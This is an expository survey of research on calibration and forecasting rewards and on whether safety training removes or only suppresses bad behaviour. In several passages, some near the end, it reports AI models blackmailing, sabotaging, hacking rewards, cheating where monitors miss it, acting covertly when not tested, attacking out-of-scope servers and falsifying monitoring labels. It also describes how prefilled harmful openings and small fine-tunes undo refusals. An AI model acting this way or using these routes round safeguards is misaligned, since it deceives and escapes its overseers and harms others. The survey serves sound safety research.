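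Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Substituting the expected Brier score gives an expected reward of

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it gives a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 if it gives a confidence of 1. The highest average reward is *p*², where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. This rises with *p*, so the model also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

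Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier term in the combined reward with a logarithmic one causes the same problem. The 60% answer, stated honestly, would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while the deliberately wrong answer would get 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for scoring rules whose penalties stay within a suitable limit, but the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

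Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

They measured *calibration*, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Expected calibration error* is calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

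| Training | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: calibration error | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On unfamiliar tasks, training on correctness alone made calibration worse, while RLCR nearly halved the untrained model's calibration error. A model could achieve some of this improvement by lowering its confidence on every answer, so Damani and colleagues also measured AUROC, which is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance). On these tasks, AUROC was 0.54 before training, 0.50 after training on correctness alone and 0.68 after RLCR. The RLCR model had therefore learned something about which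 of its answers were likely to be wrong.

Asking the model to think about its uncertainty accounted for little of the improvement. On unfamiliar tasks, the correctness-trained model still had an error of 0.39 when the prompt asked for this analysis, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.26 without it.

This is better evidence of propagation than the Go defences provided, but the lesson was considerably weaker outside the training distribution. An error of 0.21 means stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average, seven times as much as on familiar questions. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

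### When answering is worth the risk

A developer can instead penalise wrong answers directly and give nothing for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and "I don't know" 0, answering has an expected reward of *p* − λ(1 − *p*). That is positive only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 10 the threshold is 91%, and with λ = 100 it is 99%.

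Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model on logic puzzles, each with a different λ. With λ = 0, the model almost always answered and was wrong about 15% of the time. With λ = 1, it was wrong less than 2% of the time and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With λ = 10, it abstained too often at first, on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, then returned to about 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, it stopped answering altogether, like the theorem prover in Li and Shi's inaction trap.

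On harder competition mathematics, with a 4-billion-weight model, the trade-off was more gradual. Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, but abstentions rose from near zero to 34%. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25%, and the model still solved 87.6% of the problems.

Each of these models had learned one threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a single model to adjust its threshold to the penalty λ, which they drew at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each problem and stated in the prompt. A model that had learned the rule would use thresholds from 0% to 91%, depending on λ. A model that ignored the stated penalty would do best to treat every penalty as the average, 3.6, and answer whenever it was more than 78% sure.

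The model learned a level of caution more than a rule for adjusting its caution to the penalty. It abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points over the full range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. Another model, trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the first model treated the changing penalties partly as noise, and they consider finding a better method an open problem. They tested this on only one small model.

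### Whether to train on the costs

The λ method accounts for how harmful a mistake is during training, while RLCR leaves that to the user, who can later apply a threshold to the model's confidence. The economist David Autor and colleagues compared these two approaches for ordinary classifiers in *Misaligned by Design* (November 2025). In two applications, including the harm from errors in the loss led to worse decisions than training without it and adjusting the predictions afterwards.

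This is surprising, because in theory the approaches are equivalent. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, so that a doctor should act whenever the probability exceeds 1%. One option is to weight the loss:

$$L = -99\,y\ln q - (1-y)\ln(1-q)$$

where *y* is 1 if the patient has pneumonia. This loss is lowest when the odds the model reports, *q*/(1 − *q*), are 99 times the true odds. A patient with a 1% risk then gets a score of 0.5, and acting on scores above 0.5 selects the same patients as acting on true probabilities above 1%. Any difference in decisions must come from what the model learned during training.

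Autor and colleagues explain that a classifier has to learn how to tell cases apart as well as choose what to do about them. Weights that lead to the right choice can weaken the incentive to learn. For example, suppose 10% of patients are ill and the two costs are scaled to add up to 1. With equal costs, a model that knows nothing does best by flagging nobody, at an average cost of 0.05. With the 99-to-1 ratio it can flag everybody at a cost of 0.009, so perfect knowledge would save less than a fifth as much. (With a ratio of 9 to 1 the saving would be 0.09, so weighting doesn't always weaken the incentive.)

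Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite in their mathematics experiment. They compared their abstaining models with a model trained in the style of RLCR, using that model's stated confidence to decide when it should answer. The two methods did equally well when mistakes carried no penalty, but the abstaining models scored higher at every other penalty. A threshold applied after training depends on accurate probabilities, and a language model's stated confidence may be too rough. The researchers who made the comparison also proposed the abstention method. Together, the two results are a reason to test both approaches on the task at hand.

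### Using events as the answer key

In these experiments someone already knew the answers. Events determine the answers to forecasting questions, so graders don't have to rely on taste. Anything that happens after a model's training is in the future for that model, even if researchers already know the result.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used this to train OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion weights. A language model turned news articles into questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model on yes-or-no questions. Both papers gave the model background articles. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, October 2026) and *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) instead let the model search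 for evidence itself, with filters to block anything published after the forecast date. Both took their training questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events.

| Model trained | Training questions | Reward | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (OpenForecaster) | About 52,000 from news up to April 2025, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions | Correctness plus the RLCR reward (Brier score alone for yes-or-no questions) | 302 questions, May to August 2025 |
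| Qwen3-32B (*Future-as-Label*) | 5,120, with forecasts dated July 2024 to January 2025 | Logarithmic score | 500 generated and 293 human-written questions, from February 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (*Do Your Own Research*) | 2,113 | 1 minus the Brier score | 265 questions, resolved after all the training questions |
| GLM-4.5-Air (*ALPHABET*) | 1,028 events, most with several forecast dates, August 2025 to February 2026 | Negative Brier score, with deductions for bad formatting | 230 events, March to May 2026 |

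All four models improved. Turtel and colleagues reduced the average Brier score on the human-written questions from 0.247 to 0.179, and calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on yes-or-no questions, so the untrained model was barely better than chance. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. Ye and colleagues raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Their Brier scores are higher because they add up the errors over all possible outcomes. Their model's forecasts were still worse than the market's.

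In *Do Your Own Research*, training reduced calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The trained model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model, but both did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, which would score 0.25. The test was hard because Afifi and colleagues chose questions on which the market was undecided and hid the market price from the models. Still, the results show only that the model became better calibrated, not that its forecasts on these questions carried useful information.

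Using past events also makes it easy to mistake memory for foresight. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. The material a model reads may contain information from after the forecast date, or its pretraining text may already contain the outcome. The second kind may affect *Future-as-Label*. Turtel and colleagues say all their training events came after the model's knowledge ended, but Chandak and colleagues note that the Qwen3 models have no official cutoff date and that their weights came out in April 2025. Questions dated February 2025 could therefore fall within the period the pretraining text covers. Comparing the trained and untrained versions is fairer because they share that text, but training might have taught the model to make better use of what it remembered.

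A model can learn to copy answers instead of forecasting if its training questions contain them. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' program first selected had this flaw. When they trained a model without removing the leaked answers, copying earned the full reward, and the model became worse at forecasting.

### How far forecasting lessons carry

OpenForecaster's calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to the news: SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which contain difficult academic questions. Chandak and colleagues ran these tests without giving the model any articles. The RLCR results are similar, so learning to state suitable confidence seems to carry over to other kinds of questions better than many other corrections do.

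Forecasting ability carried over less reliably. When Chandak and colleagues trained the model only on questions with short written answers, it did not improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, so they had to include both kinds in training.

Ye and colleagues trained their own base model with the OpenForecaster method and tested it in a setting where it had to search for evidence. Its Brier score was 0.765 on their main test, compared with 0.731 before training, and 0.583 on a second test, compared with 0.612. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the training had no clear effect on the scores. The trained model also made fewer tool calls per forecast, 8.3 compared with 12.4 before training. It had been trained on articles collected in advance, so it could not learn to search for more evidence when a forecast failed for lack of it.

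Training with search helped the model find better evidence, but most of the gain came from making better forecasts with the same evidence. Ye and colleagues gave the articles found by the trained and untrained models to other models and compared the resulting forecasts. The trained model's articles improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one's score was better by about 0.06. It was better by 0.035 with no articles, so some of what it had learned was how to state probabilities in general.

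The form of the reward affects which questions a model tries to answer. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected RLCR reward is at best *p*², so a guess with a 10% chance has an expected reward of at most 0.01. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Counting correctness a second time raises the maximum expected reward to *p* + *p*², or 0.11 for the same guess. With this change, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and the forecasts became more accurate.

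### Why one outcome teaches so little

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% and another says 90%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.01. Lower is better, so the overconfident forecaster gets the better score 70% of the time. Over many such events the first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.25, but the scores vary so much that it takes more than 80 independent events for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

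An outcome is an even poorer guide to the reasoning behind a forecast, because all the reasoning gets the same reward as the answer. Suppose half the model's arguments are sound and lead to the right yes-or-no answer 70% of the time, while the other half are worthless and lead to it 50% of the time. Then 42% of the rewarded arguments are worthless. Chandak and colleagues preferred open-ended questions for this reason. If the answer is a name, and worthless arguments lead to the right one only 2% of the time and sound ones 35%, about 5% of the rewarded arguments are worthless.

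Averaging over many questions reduces this problem, but events from the same months can share causes. If incumbents lost most elections during the training period, training would reward a model for always predicting their defeat, and adding more questions from those months would strengthen that tendency. Sampling several forecasts for one question does not help, because the same outcome determines every sample's score.

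Ye and colleagues show that the training method GRPO can itself introduce an error, because dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can change which probability a proper scoring rule favours. For example, an event might have a 60% chance of happening while a model's samples all lie close to 90%. Under the Brier score, the upward push when the event happens is proportional to 0.1, and the downward push when it does not is proportional to 0.9. The average is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.30, which correctly lowers the forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two pushes equally strong, so the average becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and the forecast rises toward certainty.

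In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities steadily worse during training, mostly by making them too extreme, but hardly changed the accuracy of the top answer. Models therefore learned caution or overconfidence from the same failed forecasts, depending on whether the calculation included this step. Chandak, Turtel and their colleagues had also left it out.

### Forecasting one's own failure

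An agent can also forecast its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight agent to state, at every step of tasks such as simulated household chores and online shopping, the probability that the attempt would eventually succeed. Each attempt's final result served as the outcome for the forecasts at all its steps, so nobody had to judge individual actions.

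When the agent trained on live attempts at the household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. From the first step, its forecasts identified which tasks it was likely to fail, but they were much less able to distinguish a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task.

A comparable coding agent would know that it usually fails to fix a certain kind of fault, but would often not notice that its current repair was going wrong. Knowing which faults it usually fails to fix helps the agent decide when to call a person. Noticing that a repair is going wrong would be closer to a constraint that affects its other reasoning, because the agent could then abandon a bad approach.

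Simple cues can also make a trained agent's confidence seem better at predicting success than it is. In two of three environments, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success in recorded attempts about as well as the trained agent's confidence, or better. After Hathidara adjusted for those cues, the trained agent's confidence still had some predictive value in all three environments, while the untrained agent's confidence had almost none.

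### What forecasters encode but do not say

A model's stated confidence may differ from what its internal activations indicate. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues examined this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026). They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which was trained by reinforcement learning on questions published by Chandak and colleagues, and trained probes on its activations to predict whether each forecast would prove right.

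The probe's calibration error was 0.044, less than half the 0.093 of the model's stated confidence. When the stated confidence was 93%, the model was right 70% of the time. But the probe and the stated confidence were almost equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. So for this model the probe mostly corrected the scale, and a simple adjustment from 93% to 70% might have done nearly as well. There is stronger evidence of internal information missing from the stated confidence in GLM-4.5-Air, which Sarfati and colleagues had not trained to forecast. For that model, a probe raised AUROC from 0.691 to 0.783.

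The researchers also removed one news article at a time from the prompt and watched how the forecast and the written reasoning changed. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt. The probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. The 23% is rough, because the study measured changes in reasoning by overlap in wording, which could miss a change to one important sentence. The study also averaged only three forecasts per prompt, so chance may explain some of the shifts.

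When a false article was added, the model adopted the misleading evidence and openly cited it on 81% of 489 questions. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5%. The model gave weight to almost any plausible article. Its training questions came with articles from real news archives, so it was probably rarely penalized for trusting a fabricated one.

A larger model from the same family had settled most of its forecasts before it wrote any reasoning. When Sarfati and colleagues made it answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, with nearly the same confidence. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led the model to settle on the same wrong answer in 72%. When such a forecast turns out wrong, much of the text that training penalises may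 have had little to do with the mistake.

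## Whether penalised behaviour is removed or only held back

Penalties act on a model's outputs, and an output can become rare for several reasons. If the coding agent has stopped deleting tests, training may have *removed* its capacity to work out that deleting a failing test would earn the reward. The capacity may instead be *bypassed*, meaning that the computations behind the deletion are still in the weights but the usual situations no longer trigger them. Or the behaviour may be *context-bound*, so that the agent still deletes tests in some situations, such as when nobody checks. A context-bound behaviour comes back as soon as the agent gets a different kind of task, while a bypassed one comes back only if somebody alters the model or finds an unusual input.

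Developers should not always want penalised behaviour removed. An agent with no concept of deleting tests could not delete an obsolete one on request or notice a deletion in a colleague's code, so it needs both the capacity and a limit on using it. But developers would rather a model had no capacity at all to give instructions for making a biological weapon.

### Inside a model trained to avoid toxic text

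Some of the earliest direct evidence comes from GPT2-medium, a model that was small even for its time. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) located the parts of the model that produce toxic language, trained it to avoid such language, and then examined the same parts again.

In each layer of a transformer, one component consists of thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron has a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, both of which are lists of weights. If *x* is the model's internal state when it reaches that component, the component adds to it

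$$\sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The product *x* · *k*ᵢ measures how well the state matches the key. The function σ lets strong matches through and nearly blocks negative ones. When a neuron's key matches, its value makes the model more likely to produce certain words. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on about 560,000 labelled comments to find the direction in the model's internal state that marks toxic text, then searched for neurons whose values point the same way. Many of these values promoted insults and swear words. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting a single toxic direction from the state cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to between 0.245 and 0.305, depending on which one was subtracted.

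The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and the score fell to 0.208. The toxic values had hardly changed. Every weight had changed slightly, and together these changes shifted the internal state away from the toxic neurons' keys, so the neurons responded less. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. If training had reduced a match from 2 to 0.2, for example, this would bring it back to 2. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

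This is a very clear case of bypassing. But the toxicity returned because researchers who knew where to look edited the weights, so the experiment shows that the model can still produce toxic text but gives little evidence that it still tends to. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small because DPO keeps a model close to its starting point. Training without that restraint, or for much longer, might leave less of the original mechanism intact.

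### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Another 2024 study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues), compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from and found that safety training can leave most of a harmful answer unchanged. Given 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure dropped to 2.1%. Pretraining text contains plenty of refusals, so even a model without safety training tends to continue one appropriately. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing a few opening words.

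Training appears to have done much the same in the chat models. Their probabilities on harmful answers differed greatly from the pretrained models' over the first few tokens and only slightly after that. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

Reinforcement learning scores only the replies that the model itself writes. Once the model opens almost every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely writes the later parts of a harmful reply, so there is little chance to penalise them. Rare failures are slow to disappear for the same reason. Imitation of human answers, the other main training method, has a similar gap, because people do not naturally write answers that begin by helping with a crime and then refuse.

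Qi and colleagues wrote such answers and trained models on them, which changed the models' probabilities further into the reply and made them harder to divert. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extended this work by comparing ordinary DPO with a staged version on three models and measuring how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 with ordinary DPO to 9.0 with the staged version, which also made the models better at resisting supplied openings. So the shallowness comes from how developers train models, and they can reduce it. The measurement does not show whether the models can still write unsafe replies.

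A model can also hold information about harm that does not affect what it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes interrupting a harmful reply with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless text, more clearly the longer the reply had run. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the reply. By the criterion about other reasoning, the lesson was present but did not affect the next word.

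### What further training brings back

The refusals in Qi and colleagues' study depended on so few tokens that very little training was needed to undo them. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few words changed most because the chat model gave the harmful openings a very low probability, and under the gradient formula from pretraining, unlikely tokens receive the largest corrections. The later tokens were already fairly likely and needed little correction.

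*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a more general explanation, which it calls *elasticity*. It treats a language model as a compressor that can store a text of probability *p* in −log₂ *p* bits, so the model compresses best whatever it predicts best. When new training disturbs the model, its compression of each earlier dataset changes less the larger that dataset is. Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training, so the model loses much of what it learned from safety training while keeping most of what it learned from pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The theory rests on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the experiments did not follow models throughout pretraining and safety training.

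Elasticity is a reason to leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that the model has nothing to revert to. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The resulting models were much more resistant to later attempts to teach them the material than models given safeguards after pretraining, although they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic described a related method that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules of a model, which developers can switch off. These two methods come closest to real removal, but neither penalises answers. They also suit knowledge better than conduct, because developers could not filter out everything from which a coding agent might infer that deleting a test stops it from failing.

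Extensive training on a principle does not by itself protect it from a little training in the other direction. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined *midtraining*, in which developers continue pretraining on documents that describe how a model should behave. The models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice, and tested it on cases where the principles conflicted.

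After training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, a model based on GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of the test cases. When 164 of the 8,192 examples instead favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The reversed experiment had a weaker effect, reducing profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. The model that had switched to profit still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the one that had not. But as the ship the charter favoured became more expensive, the switched model chose it less often, while models trained without the conflicting examples kept choosing it.

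That fine-tuning did not penalise any answers, so it is indirect evidence about penalties. It is still relevant to how to check for a constraint, because anyone who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change in its choices.

### Good conduct in chat, worse conduct with tools

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests where they used tools and faced shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. They think that in situations this training did not cover, the models fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

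MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, deliberately produced a similar split in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They let a model learn to cheat in coding environments of the kind Anthropic uses for training, and the model went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. After ordinary safety training on chat prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it used tools. More varied safety training worked better. Similarly, when Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied instructions to chat exercises, their models improved faster on tests of harmful action, even though the tools had no use in the exercises.

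Training on documents can also change a model's answers to questions close to the documents without changing its behaviour much on other tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which an AI chooses the good action, the second on the same amount in which an AI chooses the bad one, and the third on neither. All three were then trained on reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first version scored best and the second worst. On chat tests, those two mostly scored alike, and on tasks with tools, all three had similar average scores. OpenAI tested only one kind of document, so other kinds may affect behaviour more broadly.

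In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Covert actions became much rarer but did not vanish. The models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model recognising an evaluation, just as a model might learn not to delete tests only where a grader looks. Penalising the visible signs of misconduct can also teach a model to conceal it.

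### When later rewards favour breaking the rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked what happens when a model loses reward for good conduct. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a constitution of five rules, including rules against causing harm and against gaming an evaluation. The training combined documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether the answers followed the rules. After this training, they rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

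One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain form. In 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b went from giving harmful answers to 8% of unfamiliar rewritten requests to 82%. The models with character training reached 60% after 60 steps and about the same level as gpt-oss-20b after 120. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change but did not stop it. A model trained without the rule against harm resisted the change about as much, so most of the resistance did not come from that rule.

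The constitution's rules still affected what the models wrote before acting, but no longer affected what they did. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. For gpt-oss-20b after the same training, the figure was 34%.

The other experiment rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. On programming problems that can't be solved honestly, the cheating rate of gpt-oss-20b rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. On larger software tasks, language-model monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

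But the trained models kept some of their character on tasks the new rewards did not cover. After learning to cheat in code, they still cheated only about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks. After learning to answer the rewritten requests, they lied hardly more than before on an honesty test, while gpt-oss-20b lied more.

The experiment used one small model, one round of character training for each constitution, and rewards much more perverse than a developer would choose. It still shows a limit to what earlier correction can achieve. Earlier training penalised breaking the rules, but later training rewarded it, so only what the model had retained from the earlier training could counter the reward.

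### Corrections that spread

Other recent studies have corrected failures well beyond the cases they trained on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train a small open model out of one failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, flattery, reward hacking, compliance with jailbreaks, and following instructions hidden in a document. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

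For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never been told about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the failure in nearly every comparison in *Petri* audits, in which another AI makes up adversarial conversations of one, three or five turns. The researchers did not use Petri to choose among methods, so it is a fair test of how well the corrections generalised.

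Variety seems to have mattered, as it did in Anthropic's training. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not score well by fixing only one version of a failure. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. KataGo's defenders may similarly have trained against too few styles of attack.

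These corrections made the failures less frequent but did not eliminate them. In the flattery runs that Chen and colleagues used to test the parts of their system, the agents' best methods with all parts in place closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also state that they did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where Khursheed and colleagues found problems when the rewards opposed the rules.

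In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents optimised directly for this audit, so the result is weaker evidence of generalisation, but it suggests that a small number of well-chosen examples can do much to correct failures that people can already measure.

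Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report still wider effects at OpenAI. During ordinary reinforcement learning, they included a small share of conversations that tested traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model trained with the same amount of computing but without those conversations. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour outside health.

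The improvement also held up against harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning. Prompts that told the model to play a harmful character lowered its performance less than the comparison model's, and it still responded normally to prompts asking for helpful behaviour. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, it lost somewhat less of its performance on health and far less of its good behaviour elsewhere than a model trained without reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning comparison is the weakest because, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection. Many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

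### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues compared training a model on the kind of situation in which it fails with training it on reasons. They wrote scenarios like those in which Claude had misbehaved, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant resisted, then measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

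| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists and explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

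The first two kinds of training transcript showed the same conduct but differed in how much the assistant said about why the harmful option was wrong. The advice conversations are more striking, because in them the assistant took no action and only helped a user think through a dilemma. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour than models trained on scenarios close to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

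The quality of the reasons mattered as much as their presence. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution for its models more closely. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, only slightly lower than with no further training. The reasons and the general quality of the replies improved together in these experiments, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

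Khursheed and colleagues found no such benefit. They compared constitutions that gave no reason for the rules, gave the constitution itself as the reason, or derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The models gave in about equally when rewarded for doing the opposite. One explanation is that a country's interests are a poor reason for honesty, and a model may gain little from learning it. Another is that Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a lesson generalised to new situations, while Khursheed and colleagues tested whether it withstood rewards for doing the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

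Descriptions of a rule do not always carry over to behaviour, even when no rewards work against them. Two of the seven clauses in Baines and colleagues' charter appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of these clauses with general descriptions. So explanation extends a correction to clauses that fine-tuning did not cover, though it seems to work better with examples than as a substitute for them.

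### Incidents as evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Khursheed and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which reported that the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. They also cite Anthropic's assessment of incidents in which a Claude model argued that real targets were simulated and kept attacking them. In the same month, Anthropic described cases of frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, helping with fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring other AI systems.

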